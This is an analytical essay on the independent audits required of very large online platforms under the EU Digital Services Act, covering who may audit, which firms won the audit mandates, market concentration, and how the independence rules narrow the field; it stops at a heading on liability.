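# Why so few firms audit very large online platforms, and what this suggests for audits of frontier AI developers

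## What the law requires and who may audit

The Digital Services Act (DSA), or Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the European Union's law on the duties of companies that host, sort or pass on other people's content online. It applies to marketplaces, social networks, app stores and travel sites, among others, according to the European Commission's introduction to the law, *The Digital Services Act*. The largest services have the strictest duties, including paying for an independent audit of their compliance with the law every year. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the world's biggest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 such audits, although the DSA does not reserve the work for accountants.

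### Which services need an audit

The audit duty applies to a service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has formally designated it a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine". Both are called "designated services" here. The Commission designates services rather than companies, so one company can have several. Google had five on the Commission's list as of 6 November 2026: Search, Play, Maps, Shopping and YouTube. In *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*, Erkul Dayanc (2026) counts 28 designated services in total.

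The European Commission made its latest designations on 31 August 2026, adding Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, and classed ChatGPT as a search engine. All three have until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. A first audit report is due within a year of the duties beginning, so OpenAI will need an auditor for ChatGPT during 2027.

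Article 37 of the DSA, in the final text from the Council of the European Union, requires the provider (the company that runs the service) to undergo an audit at least once a year at its own expense. The audit covers all of Chapter III of the law. Some duties in that chapter are simple to check, such as publishing a report on content moderation every six months and keeping a public archive of the advertisements the service shows. Others require judgement. Under Articles 34 and 35, the provider must identify the "systemic risks" of its service, including risks to elections, public health, minors and fundamental rights, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The auditor must reach a conclusion on each of these duties, and on any voluntary code of conduct under the DSA that the provider has joined.

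The provider picks the audit firm, negotiates the contract and pays the fee, but the law forbids making the fee depend on the audit's result. No public authority appoints the auditor or sets the fee.

### The audit step by step

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), or Delegated Regulation, is a second, more technical law that sets out the audit procedure. Before hiring a firm, the provider must check that it meets the legal conditions for auditors, using evidence such as past contracts between the two, certificates and earlier audit reports. The provider and auditor then sign a written agreement that lists every obligation under audit, divides up the responsibilities, fixes the dates and provides a way to settle disputes. The agreement is annexed to the final report, so outsiders can in principle see the terms on which the auditor worked.

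Next the provider gives the auditor information, including a description of its internal controls (the measures it uses to check its own compliance), an account of its algorithms and decision-making, and its benchmarks for compliance. It must also give the auditor access to its data, computer systems, staff and premises, and it may not try to influence the audit.

The benchmarks matter because the auditor bases the audit criteria on them, the standards for judging whether the provider met an obligation. Suppose a marketplace aims to answer reports of illegal goods within 48 hours. The auditor tests whether it did so, and can add a remark if it finds the target too lax. Deloitte concluded in a briefing on the final rules that the Commission had removed any suggestion that auditors might use their own criteria instead, a change that many audit firms and platforms had asked for. Audit firms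 had told the Commission that they would struggle to set criteria independently, and they worried about the comparability of results and their own independence, according to the memorandum that opens the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023), the version of the rules that went to the Council.

The arrangement lets a platform help set the standards it is audited against, but the auditor need not accept every justification the platform offers. In 2026, Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the company's reasons for not verifying ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

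Before any testing, the auditor estimates its audit risk, the chance that it will reach a wrong conclusion, separately for each obligation. Inherent risk comes from the service itself. For example, a marketplace can end up selling illegal goods, while a video site popular with children can harm them in other ways. Control risk is the chance that the provider's own checks let an error through, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. If a service is inherently risky and its internal controls are weak, the auditor has to test more to reduce the overall risk.

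For every obligation, the auditor must test the provider's internal controls and also analyse whether the provider complied, for example by using logs and records. The auditor is required to test an algorithm directly only if it has reasonable doubts or judges such tests necessary. The preamble to the European Commission's rules recommends tests for algorithmic systems in general, and mentions simulated environments, data scraping and adversarial testing as options. However, a preamble is a guide to interpreting the law and is not binding. An auditor could therefore follow the rules by mostly reading documents, even if another auditor chose to run experiments.

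The audit must provide "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. The term comes from accounting, where auditors also offer a weaker form of assurance called limited assurance. For limited assurance, an auditor does less, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and concludes only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the company's statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, it must gather enough evidence to state that the company complied or that it did not. The Delegated Regulation requires reasonable assurance for every obligation. The parties the European Commission consulted unanimously proposed that level, but some audit firms and platforms also warned that a first audit would be hard to complete at it. Their warning is understandable, because an auditor can easily give reasonable assurance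 that a report came out on time but will find it harder to do so for the effectiveness of a platform's measures against election manipulation.

The auditor then writes one conclusion for each obligation. "Positive" means the provider complied. "Positive with comments" means the provider complied, but the auditor has a remark on the benchmarks or recommends an improvement that does not affect the result. "Negative" means the provider did not comply. If the auditor cannot reach any of these conclusions with reasonable assurance, it must explain why (accountants call this a disclaimer of opinion).

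The auditor must also give an overall opinion on Chapter III, which must be negative if any of the separate conclusions is negative. A provider with forty positive conclusions and one negative gets the same overall opinion as a provider that failed on everything, so a reader who wants to compare platforms has to look at the conclusions for individual obligations. Some audit firms and platforms had told the European Commission that they would prefer overall opinions to this level of detail.

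Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must add recommendations and a timetable. The provider then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do or justifies not following a recommendation. It sends the documents to the Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the DSA in its country of establishment. It must also publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. The provider may remove confidential passages from the public version, but the authorities get the full text. The first reports came out in late 2024. The third yearly round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026, when Scott and Jahangir surveyed it.

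A negative audit opinion does not by itself lead to a fine. The European Commission must first make its own formal decision that the provider broke the law, intentionally or negligently, and can then fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By early November 2026 the Commission had fined three providers: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). The audit report, which the provider must commission and publish itself, is one of several sources of information for such a case.

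### Who may audit

Article 37(3) sets three conditions for auditors. First, the auditor must be independent of the provider and free of conflicts of interest, which rules out firms such as one that has just sold the provider consulting on the same matters. Second, it must have proven expertise in risk management and technical competence, which several firms may pool. Third, it must have a record of objectivity and professional ethics, which it shows above all by following a code of practice or suitable standards. The article does not require a diploma, professional title or minimum size. The European Commission mentions practical experience in managing risks, academic activity and scientific publications as possible proof of expertise, so a research group could in principle qualify.

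The provider is the first to check whether its auditor meets these conditions, including independence from it. Its compliance officers organise and supervise its side of the audit, and the European Commission expects them to receive the documents they need to assess whether the auditor is independent.

Two things restrain the provider. The supporting evidence goes into annexes to the audit report, where the authorities can read it, and the following year's auditor must examine whether the provider met its Article 37 duties in the year before. The second restraint seems weak when the provider rehires the same firm, because the firm then reviews whether its own appointment was proper, though it must explain in the report what steps it took to stay objective. According to the DSA's preamble, auditors whose independence and technical competence are "not beyond doubt" should resign or decline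 the work.

Neither the DSA nor the Delegated Regulation creates a licence, an approval procedure or a public register for DSA auditors, although the DSA provides an official status for other outsiders who scrutinise platforms. A researcher who wants access to a platform's internal data must apply to a Digital Services Coordinator to become a "vetted researcher" and, under the text from the Council of the European Union, prove independence from commercial interests. An organisation that wants platforms to prioritise its reports of illegal content must apply to become a "trusted flagger", and under Article 22 of the *Digital Services Act* the Commission lists successful applicants in a public database.

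Legally, then, a consultancy, a law firm or a small company that specialises in algorithms needs a client but no one's permission to audit a platform. Some firms other than the largest accountants have tried to enter the market. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit* is a sales page from a smaller accounting network, and it does not show that any platform has hired the firm. FTI Consulting, which is not an accounting firm, audits AliExpress and Pornhub.

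But because auditors do not need a licence, newcomers lack the simplest way to show that they qualify. A provider that hires an unknown firm must itself vouch for the firm to the Commission, which can fine the provider. This probably favours well-known firms, although it is unclear from the rules alone how much it influences compliance departments.

The lack of a register of eligible firms also makes the market hard to study, because nobody can count the firms that could audit a platform but do not. The published reports show only which firms accepted a mandate, meaning an engagement to audit one designated service for one yearly round. Readers cannot tell from them whether any other firm never bid, bid and lost, or turned a platform down.

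The auditors whose names are least likely to be questioned are the Big Four, the largest accounting networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). They mainly audit company accounts, but the same methods (gathering evidence, testing a company's controls and signing an opinion that outsiders can rely on) also work for other subjects, such as emissions figures or data security. They already have the staff, procedures and corporate clients, so every new reporting duty is a chance to sell more of the same service. Deloitte already has a global lead for "Algorithm and AI Assurance", a partner who is listed as a contact on its DSA briefing.

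The condition on professional ethics suits such firms because they can point to the codes and standards that bind accountants. In the consultation, some large audit firms asked to apply existing audit standards to the new audits. The European Commission neither imposed those standards nor ruled them out. Its template for the audit report has a field for whatever standards the auditor used. An accounting firm can list the ones it already follows, while a specialist in algorithms has to find a suitable code or standard. Article 44 of the DSA also requires the Commission to promote voluntary standards written specifically for these audits.

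## Which firms took the audits and which stayed out

Most platforms hired accounting firms. Of the 19 designated services audited in the 2024 round, EY audited ten, Deloitte four and KPMG three. PwC, the other Big Four firm, audited none. Only X and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, hired other kinds of firm. X chose FTI Consulting, whose lead on the audit came from its forensic and litigation practice. Wikimedia chose Holistic AI, a small firm that specialises in algorithms.

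One published count differs. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, an academic study of the first 19 reports, gives EY nine audits, but then the firms' totals add up to only 18. The EY clients she lists (Apple, Meta, Alphabet, Pinterest and Snapchat) ran ten designated services between them, so the correct figure is ten. That also fits the total of 17 for EY, Deloitte and KPMG given by Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

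### The auditors in each round

| Company | Designated services | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Maps, Play, Search, Shopping, YouTube | EY | EY | Unconfirmed |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram | EY | EY | Unconfirmed |
| Apple | App Store | EY | EY | Unconfirmed |
| Pinterest | Pinterest | EY | EY | Unconfirmed |
| Snap | Snapchat | EY | EY | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft | Bing, LinkedIn | Deloitte | Deloitte | Unconfirmed |
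| Booking.com | Booking.com | Deloitte | Deloitte | Unconfirmed |
| Zalando | Zalando | Deloitte | Deloitte | Unconfirmed |
| Amazon | Amazon Store | KPMG | KPMG | Unconfirmed |
| TikTok | TikTok | KPMG | KPMG | KPMG |
| Alibaba | AliExpress | KPMG | Changed, new firm unconfirmed | FTI Consulting |
| Wikimedia Foundation | Wikipedia | Holistic AI | Holistic AI | Unconfirmed |
| X | X | FTI Consulting | BDO | Unconfirmed |
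| Pornhub's owner | Pornhub | Not yet due | FTI Consulting | FTI Consulting |
| Shein | Shein | Not yet due | Unconfirmed | Deloitte |
| Stripchat's owner | Stripchat | Not yet due | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| XVideos's owner | XVideos | Not yet due | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Temu | Temu | Not yet due | No report by December 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| XNXX's owner | XNXX | Not yet due | No report by December 2025 | Unconfirmed |

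Most of the 2025 column is based on Albert's comparison of the first two rounds. Of the 19 services that had published two sets of reports by then, only X and AliExpress had changed auditor, so the column repeats the 2024 names for the other 17. Google confirmed that it had appointed EY again for its services, and EY finished a separate report on each of them on 27 August 2025.

X dropped FTI Consulting after a relatively critical first report and hired BDO, an accounting network outside the Big Four. Both firms' reports (FTI Consulting, 2024; BDO, 2025) carry London addresses, so a firm evidently does not need to work from inside the EU to be hired.

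The entry for Pornhub in 2025 is inferred from Scott and Jahangir, who describe FTI's 2026 finding against the site as the second in a row, which implies that FTI did the earlier audit too. Albert does not name AliExpress's new auditor. FTI had the mandate by 2026 but may have taken over in either year.

The number of reports grew more slowly than the number of designated services. According to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*, 19 of the 25 services designated by late 2024 published in the first round. The other six were designated later, and their first audits were not yet due. All 25 had an audit duty in the second round, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 23 had published by December 2025. KPMG, which wrote some of the reports itself, compared the results by platform but not by auditor.

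### Why two services had no report in 2025

The two missing services were Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, and XNXX, a pornography site. KPMG gives no reason for the gap, but it may be due to timing rather than a lack of willing auditors.

A newly designated service has about four months before the extra duties apply (Singsit, 2024, *Temu designated as VLOP under EU Digital Services Act rules*). The European Commission's deadlines allow another year for the first audit report and three months more for its publication, so the report can come out about 19 months after designation.

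The Commission designated Temu on 31 May 2024, and the company had until the end of September to comply, according to Agence Europe's *Chinese online sales platform Temu falls foul of DSA* (2024). Its first audit was therefore due around the end of September 2025 and had to be public by about the end of December. The Commission designated XNXX on 10 July 2024. By the same calculation, its audit was due in November 2025 and had to be public by about February 2026. KPMG's sample consists of reports published in late November and early December 2025, before either company's publication deadline.

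Other platforms have kept to this timetable. According to Tech Policy Press, the pornography sites that the Commission designated in December 2023 published their first risk reports 19 months later, in July 2025. Given this timetable, the absence of Temu and XNXX from the second round does not show whether either had an auditor.

### Concentration by service and by company

Three firms hold 17 of 19 mandates, or 89%. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a common measure of market concentration, also reflects how unevenly the work is spread among them. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000.

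The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, which is the sum of firms' squared percentage shares, was about 3,518 for the 2024 mandates. EY's 52.6% share contributed 2,770 points, Deloitte's 21.1% contributed 443 and KPMG's 15.8% contributed 249. FTI and Holistic AI had one mandate each and contributed 28 points apiece.

However, the index counts Google's five services as five separate wins for EY, when Google probably made one purchasing decision. If Google had picked PwC and every other company had kept its auditor, the index would have fallen to 2,133. Because one customer's choice can move the index by almost 1,400 points, it isn't a very good guide to how many firms can compete for the work.

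Counting each company once gives a measure of concentration that depends less on any one client's choice of auditor. The 19 services belonged to 13 companies, with LinkedIn and Bing both counted under Microsoft. EY had five of these companies as clients, Deloitte three, KPMG three, and FTI and Holistic AI one each. The HHI falls to about 2,663 and the three-firm share to 85%. If Google had gone to PwC, this HHI would have fallen by less than 500 points.

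| Measure | 2024, by service | 2024, by company | 2025, by service | 2025, by company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits or clients | 19 | 13 | 23 | 17 |
| EY's share | 53% | 38% | 43–61% | 29–53% |
| Share of EY, Deloitte and KPMG | 89% | 85% | 70–87% | 59–82% |
| HHI | 3,518 | 2,663 | 2,401–4,140 | 1,557–3,356 |

Both 2024 figures are high by the standards of competition authorities. Under the US merger guidelines of 2023, a market above 1,800 points counts as highly concentrated. Under the European Commission's 2004 guidelines on horizontal mergers, a merger that adds 150 points or more can face closer scrutiny in a market above 2,000.

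These thresholds are meant for screening mergers, and authorities usually apply them to shares of revenue. A simple count gives the audit of Zalando the same weight as the audit of Google Search, although the fees may be very different. The index also can't be very low when there are so few customers. It would have been 769 even if all 13 companies had hired different auditors. It was actually about three and a half times that, so the small number of customers explains only part of the concentration.

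EY's lead also varied by type of service. In the first round, it audited five of the eight social media platforms but none of the three big retail marketplaces (AliExpress, Amazon and Zalando), according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. Two clients, Google and Meta, accounted for seven of its ten mandates.

### Whether newcomers changed the picture

The 2025 figures are ranges because the auditors of AliExpress, Shein, Stripchat and XVideos in that round are unconfirmed. EY, Deloitte and KPMG had between 16 and 20 of the 23 mandates, depending on how many of those four they audited. Their joint share fell from 89% to between 70% and 87%.

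The HHI is less certain because the auditors' names are missing for four services. The low end of its range applies if four different newcomers audited them. The high end applies if EY audited all four, which seems unlikely because a year later Deloitte was auditing Shein and FTI was auditing AliExpress. Counted by company, the HHI is below the American threshold of 1,800, but only at the low end.

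Little of the fall came from clients leaving the three large firms. Four services reported for the first time in 2025, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* also records, and at least one of them, Pornhub, used a firm other than these three. Of the 11 companies that EY, Deloitte and KPMG audited in 2024, all but AliExpress stayed with the same firm. BDO, an accounting network, entered the market by replacing FTI, a consultancy, so it took no client from the Big Four. By 2026 the three firms had gained Shein, and AliExpress was still their only confirmed loss.

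Firms outside the Big Four look stronger if one counts only the audits that were open to a new firm. The second round had eight of these, because X and AliExpress changed auditor and six services needed their first audit. For four of the eight, it is known which firm ended up with the work by 2026. FTI got two (AliExpress and Pornhub), BDO one (X) and Deloitte one (Shein). Firms outside the Big Four thus took three of those four, compared with two of 19 in the first round.

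I would not make too much of four cases, and they aren't a random sample.

Commentators identified these auditors because the clients were in the news, and clients with less press coverage may have hired the large firms. X, AliExpress and Pornhub have also all had trouble with regulators or their own auditors, so they may have wanted something different from an auditor than Booking.com does, or had fewer firms to choose from.

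Eleven of the 13 original companies kept their auditor for the second round, so few clients were available to other firms. The schedule gives a busy compliance department one more reason to renew. EY's second set of Google reports covered the year to 31 May 2025 and was finished in late August, when the next audit year had presumably been running for almost three months. A replacement firm would have had to catch up with a period already under way. This is manageable, as FTI began its audit of X in March 2024 and finished it that August.

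### The firms that are missing

PwC is the most notable firm with no known mandate. It is as large and well known as the three firms that dominate the work, and it has the same background in assurance. But it had no mandates in 2024, none of the 19 in 2025 whose auditor is known, and none of the four confirmed for 2026. It could still have audited AliExpress, Shein, Stripchat or XVideos in 2025, or one of the many services whose 2026 auditor is unconfirmed.

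Mazars, an accounting network that has traded as Forvis Mazars since 2024, is also missing from every confirmed entry. It said in 2023, before the first round, that it stood ready to contribute. Grant Thornton now advertises Article 37 audits, but it is missing from the confirmed entries too. Both firms have publicly shown interest, but that doesn't establish that either ever submitted a bid.

Holistic AI is the only algorithm specialist with a confirmed audit mandate. It remained Wikipedia's auditor in 2025, but its role in 2026 is unconfirmed. Zornetta describes the choice of Holistic AI as an exception, and as an alternative approach that may bring more platform-specific expertise. Specialists could also join an audit led by another firm, though FTI listed only itself for the 2024 audit of X.

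### Four possible explanations

No named firm is publicly known to have refused an Article 37 audit, and no known tender account or interview explains which firms competed for a mandate and why the losing bidders lost. Why any particular firm stayed out can therefore only be inferred, and there are at least four possibilities: it may not have bid, may have bid and lost, may have had a conflict of interest, or may have preferred to sell advice.

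The first would be easy to establish from a platform's list of invited firms and their replies, or from a firm's own statement. Without either, an outsider can't distinguish a firm that ignored an invitation from one that never got one. The difference matters because if platforms invite only the Big Four, Grant Thornton's advertising will win it few audits, however willing it is to do them.

A more ordinary explanation is that PwC may have competed for audits and won none. Eleven companies hired a Big Four firm in 2024. If each of the four firms had an equal chance with each company, and the companies chose independently, PwC would have won nothing about 4% of the time. But PwC is of interest only because it was the firm left out, so the more relevant figure is the chance that at least one of the four would win nothing, which is about 17%. This does not prove that PwC competed, but it does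 show that its absence does not require a special cause.

The calculation doesn't work for Mazars or Grant Thornton, because nobody would assume they had the same chances as EY. The most useful evidence about them would be a bid, the platform's scores and the price. Platforms are mostly private companies and don't have to publish these details, though public authorities often do.

A conflict of interest, by contrast, rules a firm out only for a particular client. Zornetta notes that an auditor must not have sold non-audit services to the platform in the previous 12 months, and that the ban extends to other firms in the auditor's network. A consulting contract with Meta could therefore bar a firm from auditing Meta but would not stop it from auditing Zalando. Conflicts alone could explain why PwC had no clients in 2024 only if it had one with every company, out of the 13, that might otherwise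 have chosen it. This is possible for a network of PwC's size, but nobody has published the list of contracts that would show it.

The audit reports don't show which other firms a platform ruled out. Their annexes cover only the eligibility of the chosen firm, as in BDO's report on X.

The last possibility is that some firms would rather advise platforms than audit them. Advice can continue all year and need not end in a public opinion that a regulator may contradict. But a firm can do both by advising one platform and auditing another. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* advises platforms to review which of their contractors hold data that an auditor may need, and invites them to get in touch, while Deloitte also audits at least four services. KPMG's benchmark study ends with a list of contacts for DSA compliance. Showing that PwC or Mazars preferred advice would require evidence that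 it had turned down or avoided audits to protect consulting work, such as a partner's account or an internal decision.

These explanations can overlap. A firm might sell DSA advice to a platform, become ineligible to audit it and therefore not bid. This is a conflict if the firm signed the consulting contract before it knew about the audit, but a preference for advisory work if it signed afterwards, knowing it would lose the audit. The contract dates would show which explanation applies, but they are not public.

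Zornetta makes the main argument that the supply of auditors is small. She reasons that few organisations combine experience in risk management, technical skill and knowledge of the DSA's subject matter, and that the independence rules exclude some of those. She also writes that many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms they audited, so it is unclear why such ties would have excluded PwC but not EY. Her argument is plausible, but she deduces it from the legal requirements and does not report what any firm decided. It is much better evidence that some firms could not have taken certain audits than that firms were offered audits and declined.

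The next appointments could help distinguish between the explanations. OpenAI, Reddit and Roblox all need a first auditor for 2027. If one of them disclosed how many firms it approached and how many replied, that would be better evidence about the supply of auditors than the names on all the reports so far.

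## How the independence rules narrow the choice of auditor

Under Article 37(3)(a) of the DSA, a firm cannot audit a platform that it has recently advised on the matters under audit. A large accounting firm therefore has to choose between auditing a platform under the DSA and advising it on the DSA. The firm that already audits the platform's accounts usually has the least advisory work to give up. This may help explain why, of eight large American companies with designated services, seven hired their financial auditor for the DSA audit too.

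### The tests in Article 37(3)(a)

The general rule against conflicts of interest in the Council of the European Union's text also covers "any legal person connected to that provider", so a consultancy can't avoid it by working for the platform's parent company instead. The words "in particular" introduce three specific tests, so a firm could pass all three and still have a conflict.

The test most likely to exclude a firm concerns its other work for the platform. The firm must not have provided "non-audit services related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit began, and it must commit to not providing them in the 12 months after the audit ends. Assuming that the general rule on conflicts also bars these services during the audit, a firm that conducts a six-month audit cannot provide them to the platform for two and a half years. A firm that audits the same platform every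 year is barred continuously, because each new audit begins less than 12 months after the last one ends.

Tax advice would normally fall outside the test, since it has little to do with the DSA. But the audit covers content moderation, advertising and recommendation algorithms, and much of what a technology consultant sells to a social network could be related to one of these.

It is less clear whether the test also covers the auditor's sister firms. The article extends the ban to companies connected to the platform, but it has no equivalent provision for firms connected to the auditor. If Zornetta is right that the test covers the auditor's whole network, a Big Four office in California that consults for a platform could disqualify the network's Dublin office from auditing that platform.

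Under the next test, a firm may not have provided Article 37 audits to the same provider "during a period longer than 10 consecutive years". The first audits took place in 2024, so this limit will not exclude any firm until the 2030s and can't explain why any are absent now. EY has audited Meta's accounts since 2007, according to Meta (2026), but those years don't count towards the ten because the limit covers only DSA audits.

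The last test, the ban on fees "contingent on the result of the audit", excludes no firm willing to work for an ordinary fee.

### What counts as a conflict

Recital 8 of the Delegated Regulation lists services that conflict with an auditor's independence. They include consulting on governance or software, training, developing or maintaining systems, and moderating content as a subcontractor. The list also covers helping to design the provider's internal controls and assessing its DSA compliance for internal purposes, even if the firm only ran a one-off test of a moderation system. A firm that runs a trial audit to prepare a platform for the official audit therefore can't conduct the official one for at least a year.

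Under the same recital, however, the rule "should not exclude" firms that have performed statutory financial audits, which are the legally required audits of company accounts. Such an audit does not count as a non-audit service, and the European Commission evidently did not want platforms to lose those firms as candidates.

Under Recital 7, firms that pool their expertise for a DSA audit must each be independent, and so must every subcontractor. An accounting firm that lacks engineers can bring in a specialist in algorithms only if the specialist has not recently worked on the platform's systems, which may rule out the specialists who know those systems best.

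Because the preamble isn't binding, these examples leave some doubt about which services are forbidden. In its response to the consultation on the draft rules, Mazars (2023) asked the European Commission to define the forbidden services further and list the specific cases in a core article, arguing that this would improve "bidding predictability". The Commission kept its examples in the preamble.

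The request makes sense from a bidder's point of view. A firm that trained a platform's moderators last spring, for example, needs to know whether that work rules it out before it spends money on a bid. It also needs some confidence that the platform's lawyers and the Commission will agree. Without that confidence, a cautious firm might not bid. However, Mazars did not claim that uncertainty had kept it from bidding, and it wrote more than a year before the first audit reports were due.

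### An audit client or an advisory client

Big accounting firms already make this kind of choice in their financial audit business. According to EU Monitor figures for 2021, firms that audited public-interest entities (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers) earned 11% of their turnover from non-audit services to companies they audited and 56% from such services to companies they did not audit. Some of this gap exists because each firm audits only a small share of companies. Still, taking on a new audit client can mean giving up some of the larger source of income.

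Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm earns €4 million a year from advising a platform on its DSA controls, of which €1.2 million is profit. The platform offers it a six-month audit for €3 million, of which €0.6 million would be profit. To take the audit, the firm must give up 30 months of advisory work, which would have earned it €3 million in profit. It would therefore be €2.4 million better off turning the audit down.

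If the firm expects to keep the audit for ten years, it would earn €6 million from the audits but have to stay out of advice for 11.5 years, at a cost of €13.8 million. That cost falls from €3 million to about €1.4 million per audit, because the waiting periods at the beginning and end are spread over ten audits.

If the advisory contract is smaller, repeated audits can be worth taking even when a single one is not. For a firm that made only €0.3 million a year from advice, a single audit would cost €0.75 million and still not be worth taking, but ten audits would cost €3.45 million and bring in €6 million. Such a firm has good reason to want a long relationship with the platform, but the DSA does not guarantee that it will be hired for a second year.

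These sums assume that the firm would otherwise have kept the advisory work and that its staff could not have advised another platform instead. If they could, the loss would be smaller. No firm has published real figures for this choice.

### Whether platforms hire the auditor of their accounts

A firm that wouldn't otherwise sell DSA advice to a platform loses no advisory work by auditing it. We might therefore expect the firm that audits a company's accounts to often do its DSA audit too, because it already can't do most advisory work there and so has the least to lose.

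The legal part of the hypothesis is roughly right but too strong. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) restricts which non-audit services an auditor may sell to a public-interest entity it audits. In the US, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars a listed company's auditor from providing it with services such as designing its financial information systems or running its internal audit. The auditor may provide other services if the company's audit committee approves them beforehand. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, permitted services costing up to $500,000 count as approved in advance, and the committee or its delegate must explicitly approve anything above that.

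The table compares the two auditors at eight listed American companies in 2024.

| Company | Auditor of the accounts | DSA auditor | Same firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | EY | EY | Yes |
| Meta | EY | EY | Yes |
| Apple | EY | EY | Yes |
| Snap | EY | EY | Yes |
| Pinterest | EY | EY | Yes |
| Microsoft | Deloitte | Deloitte | Yes |
| Booking Holdings | Deloitte | Deloitte | Yes |
| Amazon | EY | KPMG | No |

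Seven of the eight companies match, and they ran 13 of the group's 14 designated services. Some matches would occur by chance because EY is common in both columns. Randomly shuffling the eight DSA appointments among the companies would produce about four matches on average. Seven is the most possible with these appointments and would occur in one in 28 shuffles. With eight companies, this is suggestive but not conclusive.

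The fees that companies disclose give a more direct test. If the hypothesis is right, EY should have had little consulting income to lose at its DSA clients just before the first audits. Meta's *Publicly Traded Corporate Disclosure Statement* (2025) shows that Meta paid EY $30.3 million in 2023, of which $0.8 million was for tax advice and only $3,000 was for services outside the audit, audit-related and tax categories. Alphabet paid EY $1.6 million in the equivalent "other" category that year, about 4% of EY's total fees from Alphabet, according to its *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024). EY therefore had almost no consulting income to lose at Meta, and not much at Alphabet.

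EY's income from both companies then rose in the year of the first DSA audits. Meta's audit-related fees rose from $1.7 million in 2023 to $7.2 million in 2024, and were $7.0 million in 2025. Meta says this category includes DSA work but gives no separate figure for it, so the $5.5 million rise is only a rough guide to what EY charged for auditing Facebook and Instagram.

Alphabet's figures are harder to interpret. Alphabet (2026) reports that "all other fees" to EY rose from $1.6 million in 2023 to $21.2 million in 2024, then fell to $19.4 million in 2025. The timing and the number of Google services suggest that this category includes the DSA audits, but Alphabet describes it only as permitted services not covered by the other categories. If most of the money was instead for consulting, EY did far more advisory work for Alphabet than the hypothesis assumes. That work would be a conflict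 of interest only if it concerned the matters under audit.

Amazon is the exception among the eight. In its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Amazon asked shareholders to ratify EY as the auditor of its accounts, and EY's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* covers Amazon's sustainability figures for 2025. EY was thus willing to do several kinds of assurance work for Amazon, but KPMG did the DSA audit. The reason isn't public. Amazon may have wanted a second firm, KPMG may have made a better offer, or EY may have had a conflict.

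Alibaba, which is outside this group, is another exception, since PwC audited its accounts but KPMG did the DSA audit of AliExpress. PwC had no known DSA clients. It did not audit the accounts of any of the eight American companies, so if platforms tend to approach their financial auditor first, PwC could have missed most of the market without turning down any work. But it didn't get the work at Alibaba either, where it should have had the same advantage as EY had at Meta.

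I think the pattern in the table is probably real. One possible reason is that the auditor of the accounts has less advisory work to give up. Another is that it already knows the company's systems and staff and has already had to show that it is independent. Meta's audit and privacy committee, for example, receives a letter from EY about the firm's independence and discusses it with EY. Meta's compliance department can start from that work when it checks a DSA auditor for conflicts. This would favour EY even if it had never considered selling Meta any advice.

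Grant Thornton offers to do a platform's DSA audit where it does not audit the platform's accounts. It thus seems to treat the accounts audit as a reason not to do the DSA audit, although recital 8 permits a firm to do both. It also offers to help platforms fix audit findings, but under the 12-month rule it could not do that work for a platform and then audit the platform's compliance a few months later.

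### From four firms to one

The rules can shrink a list of candidates quickly. For example, a hypothetical video platform invites four large firms to bid for an audit that will run from 1 March to 31 August 2027. All four already have some connection with the company.

| Firm's connection with the platform (invented) | Eligible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audits the accounts and prepares tax returns | Yes | Neither is advice on DSA matters |
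| Helped design the controls on content moderation until June 2026 | No | The work ended less than 12 months before the audit |
| Maintains the recommendation system under a contract with the parent company | No | The parent company is connected to the provider |
| Hopes to win a three-year contract for DSA advice | Yes, if it gives up the contract | It must stay out of such advice until the end of August 2028 |

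Two firms are legally eligible, but the one that hopes to win the advisory contract may prefer to wait for that contract rather than take the audit. That would leave only the firm that audits the platform's accounts, and the platform would have little power to negotiate the fee.

The remaining firm might also want help auditing the platform's algorithms. If its usual specialist tested the platform's moderation software in autumn 2026, that specialist can't join the audit, even as a subcontractor. The firm has to find another or do the work itself.

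For a real platform, outsiders can fill in only part of such a table. Meta's payments to EY are public because EY audits its accounts. Companies don't have to publish a similar breakdown of what they pay other firms, so outsiders can't tell whether Deloitte, KPMG and PwC were eligible in 2024.

A platform can keep more firms eligible by planning its consulting purchases at least a year ahead, for instance by using one firm for all its DSA advice and leaving the others free to bid. Newly designated services have less time to do this. Reddit and Roblox need their first audits during 2027. If testing began in June 2027 and the 12 months were counted back from then, the ban would reach back to June 2026, almost three months before the European Commission designated the two services. A firm could therefore be barred from the audit because of advice it sold before the platform had to hire an auditor.

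## Liability and the risk of signing an opinion

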